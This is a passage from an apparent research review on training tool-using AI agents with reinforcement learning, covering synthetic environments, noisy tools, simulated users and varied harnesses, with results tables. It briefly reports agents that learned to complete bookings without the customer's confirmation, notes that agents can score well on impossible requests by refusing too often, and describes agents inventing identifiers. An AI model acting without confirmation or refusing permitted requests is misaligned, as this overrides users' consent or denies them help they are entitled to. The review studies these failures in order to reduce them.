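The starting scores are those of Qwen3-8B as released, so the 20-point rise measures the effect of the whole training process, not just of variety. Dong and colleagues also describe increasing the number of environments without holding the number of tasks constant. The flattening above 500 is still informative, because extra tasks should only have helped. (Fitting a formula to such curves, and deciding how much to discount synthetic data, is part of dividing a training budget.)

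### Eighty-five environments that passed their tests

Xu and colleagues put more work into fewer environments. One agent looks for gaps in the existing collection and searches for real documentation to fill them. A second agent writes the database and tools. A third tests whether the tools match their descriptions, run, return the right results and change the database correctly. The second agent uses the third's error reports to make revisions until every test passes or the budget for revisions runs out. This process produced 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as finance, travel and office work.

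Xu and colleagues report that these 85 train better agents than larger collections do. They compare them with Agent World Model's 526 environments and with 191 from EnvScaler, a generator that builds environments around existing sets of tasks. Their headline comparison with Agent World Model is uneven, though, because their own models first imitated 1,622 successful conversations and Agent World Model's used reinforcement learning alone. They also ran a version without imitation, which makes a fairer match. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores in their tests. (VitaBench covers food delivery, shops and travel.)

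| Training | Environments | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.3% | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| Agent World Model, reinforcement learning only | 526 | 42.3% | 28.4% | 16.5% |
| EnvFactory, reinforcement learning only | 85 | 44.4% | 29.1% | 17.0% |
| EnvScaler, imitation and reinforcement learning | 191 | 51.9% | 34.3% | 18.7% |
| EnvFactory, imitation and reinforcement learning | 85 | 49.0% | 33.7% | 18.7% |

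With similar training, models scored about as well using 85 environments as using 191 or 526. Imitation affected scores more than the number of environments did, and reinforcement learning alone lowered the τ²-bench score with either collection. EnvFactory's clearest lead was on MCP-Atlas, which tests models on real MCP servers. Its fully trained model passed 13.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for EnvScaler's. This fits the idea that tested environments with realistic tools are more useful for training than a larger number of rough ones. But the collections also differ in how their developers wrote the tasks and rewards, so the testing may not explain the lead.

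Xu and colleagues also trained on 50, 75 and 85 environments. Multi-turn BFCL scores rose each time, though the last rise was smaller. The researchers interpret this as a sign of diminishing returns, but the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before, so one would expect a smaller rise anyway.

The measured benefit of training on Agent World Model varies widely between evaluations. In Wang and colleagues' own evaluation, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 12 points on BFCL, mostly on simple tasks that an untrained Qwen3-8B often failed. In Xu and colleagues' evaluation, the untrained model already solved 84.3% of single-turn tasks, and the trained one solved 84.8%. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues made every model reach the tools through two general commands, one to list them and one to call them. Training may have taught the model this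 unfamiliar interface more than it taught tool use. On τ²-bench, Dong and colleagues found that training had raised the same model's score from 26.2% to 34.4%, whereas Xu and colleagues found a decline.

### When tools fail

Even a perfectly coded environment can mislead an agent if its tools always work. Real tools time out, return errors, cut off long results and sometimes supply wrong information. For example, an agent that has only seen complete flight lists has no reason to suspect that a list is missing the afternoon departures.

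*ASTRA* (2026), a training pipeline from the Chinese company Beike, includes failed tool calls in the examples that a model learns to imitate. It runs tools on real MCP servers where it can. When only a server's documentation is available, a language model simulates the tools, and ASTRA makes 20% of these simulated calls fail.

Its reinforcement learning stage uses environments made from question-answer data, so the two kinds of training overlap. The pipeline breaks each question into smaller ones. For example, to decide which of two cities was warmer, an agent needs the temperature in each. For each smaller question, a model writes a Python tool that returns the answer. The pipeline then merges similar tools, so that one weather tool covers both cities. During training, it also adds irrelevant tools to the list, some of them similar to the right ones. The pipeline checks only that a tool's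 output contains the expected answer, so a tool could pass by returning a stored answer without computing anything.

After both stages, Qwen3-14B's score on multi-turn BFCL rose from 44.5% to 58.1%, and its average over τ²-bench's retail and telecom domains rose from 46.1% to 57.7%. These are large gains for environments built from questions, but imitation contributed to them, and the results don't show how much the deliberate failures contributed. Tools that only return answers would also give the agent little practice at repairing a changed database.

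In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of imperfect environments. During training, a language model turned some tool results into errors and made others incomplete, misleading or padded with irrelevant detail. It also made some simulated users vaguer or less consistent. The goal stayed the same, so a careful agent could still succeed.

They added noise to at most half of the attempts at each task and calculated GRPO-style advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts, so that training would give more weight to succeeding under worse conditions. For example, suppose that half the attempts are noisy, and that the agent succeeds in 50% of clean attempts and 25% of noisy ones. In a single group, every success would have an advantage of about +1.29. With separate groups, a clean success gets +1 and a noisy one +1.73. Training started without noise.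 Whenever the gap between clean and noisy success rates fell below five percentage points, the noise became harder and more frequent.

The table compares this with the same training method without noise, for Qwen3-8B. The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench, which adds disturbances to τ²-bench.

| Test | Untrained | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, noisy | 24.1% | 31.8% | 36.4% |
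| Retail, clean | 35.3% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Airline, noisy | 23.0% | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| Airline, clean | 27.0% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Telecom, noisy | 21.1% | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| Telecom, clean | 22.6% | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training with noise raised scores by about four to six points on the noisy tests and one to three on the clean ones. The pattern was similar for a 32-billion-parameter model. In noisy retail tasks, the agent also averaged 11.4 tool calls instead of 13.7 and wrote replies about twice as long.

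The amount of noise in training matters a great deal. On noisy food-delivery tasks, the untrained model solved 11.8%, the model trained without noise solved 16.0%, and the model trained with the full method solved 21.5%. When Chen and colleagues put noise in every training attempt, the model solved only 13.3%, and it also did little better than the untrained model on clean tasks. When they put noise of constant difficulty in only some of the attempts, the model solved 20.0%.

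This is good evidence that clean environments leave out something useful. It is less clear whether the agents would cope with real failures, because several of the same researchers wrote AgentNoiseBench, and both the training noise and the test noise are artificial. The experiment also combined unreliable tools with difficult users without measuring their effects separately.

### Many environments, one generator

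Zhang and colleagues argue that agents that must adapt to new rules need practice under many different rules, and that more tasks in a fixed world cannot replace this. Their argument is conceptual, and they accept much of the case against it. They concede that better tests and rewards in existing environments may be more urgent, that an agent for one stable system may only need more tasks, and that agents can overfit to the peculiarities of synthetic worlds.

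The experiments support adding environments most strongly when there are few to begin with. Going from ten environments to a few hundred helps a lot, but Agent-World's gains shrink after 500, and training on EnvFactory's 85 environments works about as well as training on much larger collections. One possible reason is that environments from the same generator are less varied than their number suggests. Wang and colleagues found no duplicate functions and almost no overlap in tool names across their 1,000 environments, but these checks compare only the text of the code. The environments still behave alike in several ways: the user has already logged in, the request is complete, and the tools are meant to work every time. An agent can exploit these regularities in every environment.

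Using a different model to write the code doesn't obviously make the environments more varied. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen3.5, the variety hardly changed, so they attribute it to the design of the pipeline. That design probably also determines what the pipeline leaves out. Li and colleagues observe that researchers have good methods for checking whether generated environments are correct, but have done much less work on measuring how diverse or faithful the environments are.

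Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers who know which system an agent will be used in generate variants of that system, changing its layout, its contents or the way it presents results. A developer training an agent for a particular airline could vary the features of the airline's system that are most likely to change, rather than adding a thousand unrelated applications.

Developers can also choose environments according to what the agent gets wrong. Dong and colleagues had a second agent diagnose their 14-billion-parameter model's failures and generate new tasks based on them. Two rounds of this raised the model's score on MCPMark's database tasks from 29.5% to 38.1%, though each round also added training. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared equal numbers of different kinds of environments, using an agent that kept its weights fixed and collected reusable skills from them. The agent scored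 52.1% on SWE-bench Verified with skills from existing software environments and 50.4% with skills from newly generated ones. It scored higher than both with skills from environments modified to target its current weaknesses.

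## Varying what users want and how they ask

Agent World Model has a thousand applications but only one kind of customer, who always gives every detail. Real customers differ in what they want and how they ask for it. It is easy to generate new goals, such as cancelling a trip, adding a bag or claiming a refund. The table shows different ways of asking for the same goal, moving a flight from 20 to 21 May.

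| Request | What the customer says | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Move reservation 1042 to the first flight after 11 a.m. on 21 May and charge any difference to my Visa card." | Check that the ticket allows it, state the change, wait for a yes, then make it |
| Vague | "I need to fly a day later." | Look up the reservation, then ask about times and payment |
| Changing | "Move it to the 21st." Then, after seeing the flights: "Actually, make it the 22nd." | Drop the first plan and search again |
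| Mistaken | "Move my flight on the 19th to the 21st," although she is booked for the 20th | Point out the date and ask whether she means this booking |
| Impossible | Any of the above, but the ticket is basic economy | Explain the rule, leave the booking alone and offer whatever the rules do allow |

A language model can make a complete request vague by deleting details, but rewording alone won't produce the kinds of request in the last three rows. For a changing request, the simulated customer needs a second goal and a point in the conversation at which to reveal it. A mistaken request needs a database that contradicts it. An impossible request can be clear, but it needs a rule or a state that blocks it.

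### Details the agent could have looked up

A vague request may leave out something the agent can find for itself, like the reservation number, or something only the customer knows, like her 11 o'clock limit. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) has a striking result about details of the first kind. Turing, a company that sells training environments, built Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service with more than 25 tools. One request was to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request included the calendar's exact identifier, and 41% of the time when it described the calendar in ordinary language. (Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) cites the result as roughly 90% and 40%.)

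Bob has several calendars with similar names, but the agent could usually have found the right one without asking, by using its tool that lists calendars. Instead, agents took the first match without checking it, repeated the same lookup, or invented an identifier. Of 500 failed tool calls, 51% used the right tool with the wrong arguments and 23% used the wrong tool.

Turing doesn't name the models or give the number of attempts, so the reported size of the gap isn't very reliable. The result also comes from a test, so it shows a weakness but not how to fix it through training. But tasks that always supply the identifier give an agent no practice at finding one, and rewriting them with ordinary descriptions takes very little work.

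### A language model in the customer's place

Some tasks depend on details that only the customer knows, so training uses a user simulator that the agent can question. The simulator's private instruction states the customer's goal, the details she knows and sometimes her temperament. The simulator writes the opening message. The agent can then call tools, whose results the simulator doesn't see, or send a message, which the simulator answers. The episode ends when the simulator produces an end-of-conversation marker or the agent runs out of turns.

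The simulator shouldn't have access to all the information, such as the airline's database, or it would never request a flight that is full. But the verifier needs the customer's real goal, even if she never stated it clearly, to judge whether the agent met it.

The developer also has to decide when the agent should ask the user questions, since an agent that asks about everything is a nuisance. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, distinguishes eight cases according to whether the user has authorized an irreversible action, supplied all the details of the task, and supplied the necessary personal information. If only some details are missing, for example, the agent fills in the rest of the form, asks for the missing ones and submits it. If authorization is missing too, it must also ask before submitting. *SimCRAFT* (2026), which makes training data for analysing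 satellite images, switches its simulated user between an expert who states every parameter and a novice who randomly omits some. Its developers worry that an agent trained only on complete requests will fill gaps with invented defaults, such as the wrong time period.

A poor simulator can spoil training. If it reveals the 11 o'clock limit before the agent asks, the agent never learns to ask. If its messages are all polite and well organized, the agent learns to handle only that style.

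An inconsistent simulator interferes with the reward. Suppose the agent never asks about times, and the simulator happens to mention the limit in 2 of 8 attempts. Those 2 succeed and get an advantage of +1.73, while the other 6 get −0.58, although the agent behaved identically in all 8. These updates roughly cancel out, so they mainly waste computation. It is worse if the simulator departs from its instruction and accepts a 6 a.m. flight. The agent then does what the customer asked, but the database doesn't match the goal, so training discourages the correct behaviour.

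### SynthAgent's deliberately missing details

In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SynthAgent around requests that omit something important. It starts from a persona, a short description from a large public collection, of someone such as an engineer who keeps a company's servers running. Qwen3-235B describes how that person would do part of their job and generates the tools for it, about four per task. Changing the persona changes the task as well as the user's tone. The model also adds prohibitions, such as a ban on rebooting during a database repair.

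At this point the request still lists the steps: check the logs, verify the state of the database, and undo the latest release. The model rewrites it as a complaint that the checkout service is returning errors again and a request to investigate and fix the problem. It moves the decisive facts, that version 2.1 has just gone live and that the server ran out of memory, into a context that only the simulated user can read.

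The argument for doing this concerns how much a model can learn from a step. If $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$, measured against the average action there, the size of the expected update satisfies

$$\bigl\|\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)]\bigr\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\|^2}\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[A(s,a)]}$$

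When the request lists the steps, nearly every attempt follows them, so the advantages hardly vary and the update shrinks towards zero. When details are missing, attempts that ask good questions can do better than those that don't. But an agent that never asks will fail every time, and the advantages again won't vary. SynthAgent reduces that risk by giving partial credit for completing subgoals and asking the necessary questions.

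A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, simulates both the user and the tools. For consistency between tool calls, it keeps a list of the calls made so far on that task and their results, and returns the same result for an equivalent call. The list averaged only 30 entries by the end of training, so it fits in the prompt.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 15,096 of these tasks plus about 4,000 mathematics and search questions, then repeated the training with parts removed.

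| Training data | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom | τ²-bench retail | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.5% | 28.1% |
| Mathematics and search questions only | 22.0% | 26.1% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| Questions and tool tasks with complete requests | 22.0% | 28.9% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| Questions and tool tasks with missing details | 34.5% | 38.2% | 57.2% | 42.6% |

Training on the questions alone raised the τ²-bench average by 10 points, which is further evidence that question-answer data helps agents. Adding thousands of tool tasks with complete requests did not raise the average further. Hiding some of the details in those requests raised it by almost 15 points. But the version with complete requests also had no simulated user, so the gain could come from practice at conversation as much as from the missing details.

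The 14-billion-parameter model's results give some reason to think so. It improved by 17 points on BFCL's ordinary multi-turn tasks, but by only 4.5 points, from 26.5% to 31.0%, on tasks whose request lacks a needed detail. If training had mainly taught the model to notice missing details, one would expect the second gain to be larger.

### Simulated users against real ones

SynthAgent uses language models as users in both training and testing. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with simulated users helps an assistant work with real people. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B as assistants with GRPO, changing only the user simulator. Each conversation had up to five exchanges. The simulator was given the user's goal, which was hidden from the assistant. Two judge models supplied the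 reward based on the goal and the conversation.

The most basic simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. Another version opened with a real user's first message, and a third added a temperament, such as impatience. For the last simulator, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The fine-tuned model held back information, wrote ambiguously and usually ended conversations at a suitable point. The role-playing versions almost never ended a conversation.

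The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant saw responses from two assistants, chose one, and continued from it. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

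The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that same simulator, almost matching the 88.7 of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. When both talked to the fine-tuned user instead, the first scored 72.9 and the second 82.5. A developer who tests an agent only with its own training simulator would miss this difference.

An appendix to the study compares reinforcement learning with and without interaction, a comparison that research on interactive training usually lacks. For the version without interaction, Suh and colleagues cut recorded conversations off before each of the chatbot's responses. The assistant wrote that one response, and the same judges scored it. It read what real people had written but never saw any reaction to its own responses. The table shows results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real conversations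 in which the assistant writes only the last response.

| Training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing user | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing user, real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing user with temperaments | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned user | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Single responses to recorded conversations | 67.9% | 61.0% |

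On WildBench, the assistant trained on single responses beat every assistant trained with a role-playing user and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench somewhat favours single-response training because it uses the same format. In full conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the single-response one each time, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The best assistant trained with role-play scored slightly higher than the single-response one with two of the role-playing simulators, but 4.1 points lower with a simulator fine-tuned on newer conversations.

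This is strong evidence that interaction is not always better than static data. Interaction was worse than recorded text when the partner was unrealistic, and about as good or slightly better when the partner was realistic. But the assistants had no tools and no database to damage, and the human study didn't include the single-response assistant. The recorded conversations were also real dialogues rather than questions with reference answers. The choice between the basic role-playing user and the fine-tuned one made no significant difference for mathematics and programming requests, presumably because success there depends mostly on solving the problem.

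Using a larger model to role-play users doesn't fix the problems with role-play. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter simulator with a newer 32-billion-parameter one produced no significant improvement in the assistant. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to simulate users did help, raising the assistant's win rate over the untrained assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%. A stronger model writes more fluently, but real users often don't write fluently. Fine-tuning requires recordings of real users, which an airline may have but which don't exist for imaginary companies.

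### Users who leave things out

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that making simulated users less forthcoming, as real users may be, didn't help by itself.

Prompting a simulator to be vague may also change the simulated user's goals or behavior. To avoid this, Bao and colleagues had a cooperative simulator write each reply normally, then replaced each sentence, with a fixed probability, by a marker meaning "inaudible". The simulator wasn't told what the agent had missed, and the opening message was never masked. They used GRPO to train agents at several levels of masking and tested each agent at every level, on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for trains, hotels and restaurants. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5-4B.

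| Sentences masked in training | τ²-bench, none masked | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, none masked | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking hurt every agent, and training with it didn't reliably reduce the harm. The best result with masked users on ToolWOZ, 77.1%, was less than three points above the result for the agent trained on complete replies, while three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points. On τ²-bench, masked training also made the agent worse with users who gave complete replies. Mixing masking levels or raising them gradually didn't help beyond noise either. A 2-billion-parameter model trained at 40% masking scored 5.6 points higher with masked users on τ²-bench, but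 that was also within the noise. The gains in *Learning to Act under Noise*, which also made some users vaguer, may have come mostly from training with unreliable tools or from using a different algorithm.

A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agents ask five times as often after a masked message, but had almost no effect on success. Bao and colleagues also copied 150 conversations at points where masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued each in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the reward by 11 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain (25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check of the labels), but asking after every masked message recovered only 12%. Telling the agent which booking fields were missing recovered 14%. Besides asking too little, the agents seem to have trouble working out what the task still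 requires and acting on it.

Training with forthcoming users also taught the agent the bad habit of acting without confirmation. When masking hid the customer's "yes", the untrained 4-billion-parameter model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training on complete replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. Because the reward depended only on the final database and customers nearly always agreed, the agent lost nothing by skipping confirmation.

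Bao and colleagues propose changing how training assigns credit. In state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), the agent writes a hidden note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. A program reduces the note to a short key, which includes the kinds of detail already known but not their values. Turns from different attempts with the same key form a group, and each turn gets an extra advantage for doing better than the rest of its group:

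$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\gamma^{T_i - t}R_i - \bar G}{\sigma},\, -3,\, 3\right)$$

Here $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage of attempt $i$, $R_i$ is its reward, and $T_i - t$ is the number of turns left. The discount factor $\gamma = 0.95$ slightly favours finishing sooner. The group's average discounted reward is $\bar G$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards over all attempts at the task.

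Suppose 4 of 8 attempts to move the flight succeed, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the ordinary advantages are +1 and −1. Three attempts reach a point where the agent knows the new date but not the time limit. Two ask about times and succeed, after 4 and 6 more turns, and one books the 6 a.m. flight and fails. Their discounted rewards are 0.81, 0.74 and 0, which average 0.52. The questions get advantages of about +1.60 and +1.44, and the hasty booking gets −2.03. Under GRPO, the booking would get the same −1 as every harmless turn in that attempt.

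With 40% masking in training and testing, STAGPO raised ToolWOZ success from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger model and from 72.0% to 76.8% for the smaller one. On τ²-bench the larger model rose from 39.2% to 42.7%, only a point above GRPO with mixed masking. Unlike the GRPO models in this comparison, the STAGPO models were first trained to imitate 33 of their own successful dialogues. This imitation training doesn't explain the gain, since the smaller model reached only 62.5% on ToolWOZ when it had the same training followed by GRPO.

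Much of the benefit came from the training method, STAGPO, rather than from training with masked users. The larger model, trained with STAGPO on complete replies only, still solved 80.8% of ToolWOZ tasks with masked users, less than one percentage point below the version trained with masked users. For the smaller model, the difference was 3.9 points.

The masked users are also easier to handle than real ones in one respect, because the agent can see that something is missing. When a real customer forgets to mention her time limit, nothing in her request shows that she left it out.

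### Requests that cannot be met

A user simulator can make a request harder to understand, but it can't make a full flight available or change the type of ticket in the database. *ReAgent* (2026) argues that the usual ways of generating tasks leave out requests that conflict with the environment. LOGIGEN similarly objects that a task built backwards from working tool calls is always one the agent can do. Adding more of these tasks makes the training set larger but less representative, because real users state their goals without seeing the database or knowing all the rules.

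The criticism applies more to ToolVerse and Agent World Model than to *Agentic Qwen* and LOGIGEN, which deliberately include obstacles. Filtering can reintroduce the bias even in those two. If the verifier accepts only a completed change, an impossible request looks the same as a task that every model fails, and most pipelines discard such tasks.

ReAgent designs the request, the user's behaviour and the scoring together, around one state of the environment. Suppose the customer wants to move two flights, but one of the tickets turns out to be basic economy and can't be changed. The verifier should then check that one reservation changed and the other didn't. That outcome is correct only if she still wants to move the first flight when the second has to stay, so the simulator's instructions must include that preference too. If a developer just changed a ticket type in an existing task, the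 old verifier would penalise the agent for following the rules.

*ReAgent* reports consistent gains for two model sizes on three agent benchmarks, covering requests that the agent could carry out, could only partly meet, or was blocked from meeting. The gains on feasible requests matter because an agent can do well on impossible ones by refusing too often. If 30% of the training requests were impossible, an agent that refused everything would succeed 30% of the time without checking the database.

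A developer can discourage this by pairing the same request with different databases. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) builds two worlds for each of its 180 scenarios, in which two parties try to reach an arrangement. The parties should agree if a workable plan exists, decline if none does, and defer if the plan needs authorization that neither has. For the airline, a user who says "I need to fly a day later" could have an economy ticket in one database and a basic economy ticket in the other, so the agent has to read the reservation to know whether to help or refuse.

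## Training across different agent harnesses

An agent learns about a customer or a database through its harness, the program around the model. Developers often train a model in one harness and vary the tasks, environments and users inside it. But an airline assistant, for example, could run in many harnesses, and a model trained in only one may have learned habits that suit that harness rather than the job.

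*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into five components. The *system prompt* holds the standing instructions, including the airline's rules. The *tool interface* sets the tools' names and how the model must write a call. The *observation* format determines how a result looks, for example a bare list of flights or the same list surrounded by server details. *Context management* determines what happens to earlier turns when the conversation gets long. The *workflow* is any procedure the harness imposes, such as writing a plan before the first tool call.

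Changing these components can change an agent's success rate a lot, even though the task is the same and the reservation still has to end up on the right flight. In *OPENFORGE RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on ClawEval, a set of everyday assistant tasks. Before any agent training, the model solved 32.5% of the tasks in ZeroClaw, a light personal-assistant harness, but only 12.2% in OpenAI's Codex and 11.4% in OpenClaw, the larger harness that ZeroClaw imitates. One likely reason is that ZeroClaw accepts new tools directly, while in the other two the model had to read about the test's tools in instruction files.

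### Learning the harness instead of the task

The Chinese company Kuaishou trains a programming agent called KAT-Coder. Its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes three ways in which a model can overfit to a harness:

- **Format.** The model gets used to one way of writing tool calls. If it has always written them as structured function calls and a new harness expects blocks of code, more of its calls become unreadable.
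- **Context structure.** The model relies on the order in which the harness lays out the history, and behaves worse when another harness rearranges it.
- **Control flow.** The model relies on the harness to prompt it to reflect and to decide when to stop. In a harness without such prompts, it fails to plan for itself.

The KwaiKAT Team gives no figures for these, but *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does. It compares three models on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, using three programming harnesses: OpenHands, which is full-featured; mini-swe-agent, which is minimal; and Kimi-CLI, which none of the models' developers had used to collect training data.

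| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0% | Invalid output | Invalid output |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 3.6% |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1% | 64.3% | 45.0% |

The models look equally good in OpenHands. Outside OpenHands, Scale-SWE produced only malformed tool calls, so its success rate could not be measured. OpenSWE-32B still wrote valid calls in Kimi-CLI but fixed almost nothing. Orchard-SWE, which was trained on trajectories from both OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, lost about 19 points in the unfamiliar harness.

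Peng and colleagues developed Orchard-SWE and ran the unfavourable tests of the competing models, but the competing models' OpenHands scores come from those models' own papers. Another table in *Orchard* lists OpenSWE-32B's 62.4% under a different harness, SWE-Agent. The three models also differ in their tasks and teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

A second experiment in the same paper comes much closer. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one model, each on about 12,000 successful trajectories. The same teacher model produced both sets from the same source of tasks, but used a different harness for each.

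| Harness in training | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Each model scored at least 25 points lower when the harness changed. The original model scored 22.0% in OpenHands before any fine-tuning, so training on 12,000 good demonstrations in mini-swe-agent did not improve its OpenHands score and may have slightly lowered it. The model must have learned something about fixing bugs from those examples, but it couldn't use it in OpenHands.

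This experiment used only imitation. A model that learns by reinforcement learning could specialize less, or differently.

### Choosing 18 harnesses out of 243

Bai and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, varying only the harness. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write two alternatives to each component of a basic harness and instructed it not to change the others.

| Component | Original | First variant | Second variant |
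|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules inside a description of a fictional product | The same rules inside a story, with a role to play |
| Tool interface | Ordinary names | Related names, plus tools that do nothing | Meaningless names, plus tools that do nothing |
| Observations | Raw output | Output with server details added | Output with XML-style tags giving exit codes and timings |
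| Context management | Full history | Summary of older turns, with the last five kept | Summary moved to a file, with the last three turns kept |
| Workflow | Free | Plan first | Plan first, then check progress every three steps |

Five components with three versions each give $3^5 = 243$ harnesses. Bai and colleagues wanted a much smaller set in which no version, and no pair of versions, is more common than another. For example, meaningless tool names should appear equally often with each of the three workflows. Otherwise the model might learn to handle such names only when the harness also requires a plan.

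Any two components have $3 \times 3 = 9$ pairs of versions, and each harness contains exactly one of them. If every pair is to appear $\lambda$ times, the number of harnesses $N$ must therefore be $9\lambda$. Nine harnesses would be the smallest such set, but a result from the design of experiments, the Rao bound, rules it out. For $M$ components with $L$ versions each, it requires

$$N \ge 1 + M(L-1) = 1 + 5 \times 2 = 11$$

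Describing how three versions of a component differ takes two independent comparisons, so five components take ten, and the overall average adds one. Equal pairing makes all 11 quantities independent of each other, which requires at least 11 harnesses. The smallest multiple of 9 above this bound is 18. In the set that Bai and colleagues used, each version appears in six harnesses, and each pair of versions from different components appears in exactly two.

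They then gave each training task two harnesses. The program picks one of the 18 at random and adds the one that differs from it in the fewest components, which is always two in the published list. For instance, it pairs the original harness with one that has renamed tools, useless extra tools, and a workflow of planning and checking, but the same prompt, observations and memory.

The model attempts the task eight times in one harness, then tries it again in the other harness at the next training step. GRPO therefore compares only attempts made in the same harness. If a group mixed attempts from both harnesses, an attempt could receive a positive advantage just because its harness was easier.

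### What the variation gained

Bai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 300 steps on 13,500 tasks involving files and tools. They compared this with the same amount of training in the original harness alone. They tested the models on three other sets of tasks, in 18 of the remaining 225 harnesses and in Claude Code. The table gives averages over the three sets for training with GRPO.

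| Model and test harness | Untrained | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, unseen combinations | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| 4B, Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 30B, unseen combinations | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| 30B, Claude Code | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |

Averaged over both kinds of test harness, varying the training harness raised the smaller model's score from 29.8 to 39.0 and the larger one's from 37.3 to 42.8. With PPO instead of GRPO, the gains were 3.0 and 5.6 points, respectively. Both conditions used the same tasks, so a developer could get these gains from an existing list of tasks by changing only the software around the model.

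The test on unseen combinations is less strict than the test on Claude Code, whose components were not in the training set. Because of the balanced design, the model trained in 18 harnesses had already been trained on every component version in the unseen combinations, and on every pair of those versions. The model trained in the original harness had not been trained on any of the variants.

Even there, much of the advantage depends on which single harness serves as the baseline. Bai and colleagues repeated the single-harness training of the 4-billion-parameter model in three of the other harnesses. One combined the product description, renamed tools, server details, the shortest memory and the planning workflow with regular checks. Training in that harness alone gave an average of 36.1 in Claude Code, only 1.1 points below training in all 18. The original harness is unusually plain, and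 a model may mostly need practice in a complicated one to do well in Claude Code. On the unseen combinations, training in the best single harness still scored about five points below the varied training.

Training with varied harnesses barely lowered performance in the original harness. On ClawGym-Bench, one of the three test sets, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 59.82 in that harness after single-harness training and 59.63 after varied training. In unseen harness combinations, its score fell to 48.1 after single-harness training but only to 58.6 after varied training.

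The smaller model's results on two of the test sets give some idea of which parts of the method matter.

| Harnesses in training | ClawGym-Bench, unseen combinations | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, unseen combinations | PinchBench, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| 3, covering every version once | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18 chosen at random, two per task | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
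| 18 balanced, one per task | 48.2 | 43.2 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| 18 balanced, two per task | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |
| 18 balanced, four per task | 49.6 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 50.0 |

Most of the gain comes from having any variety in harnesses. Three well-chosen harnesses do about as well as 18 random ones. Giving each task a second harness helps further. Two rounds in the same harness did worse, so the improvement isn't just from seeing the task twice. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because Bai and colleagues averaged three evaluation runs of each model but don't report repeating the training.

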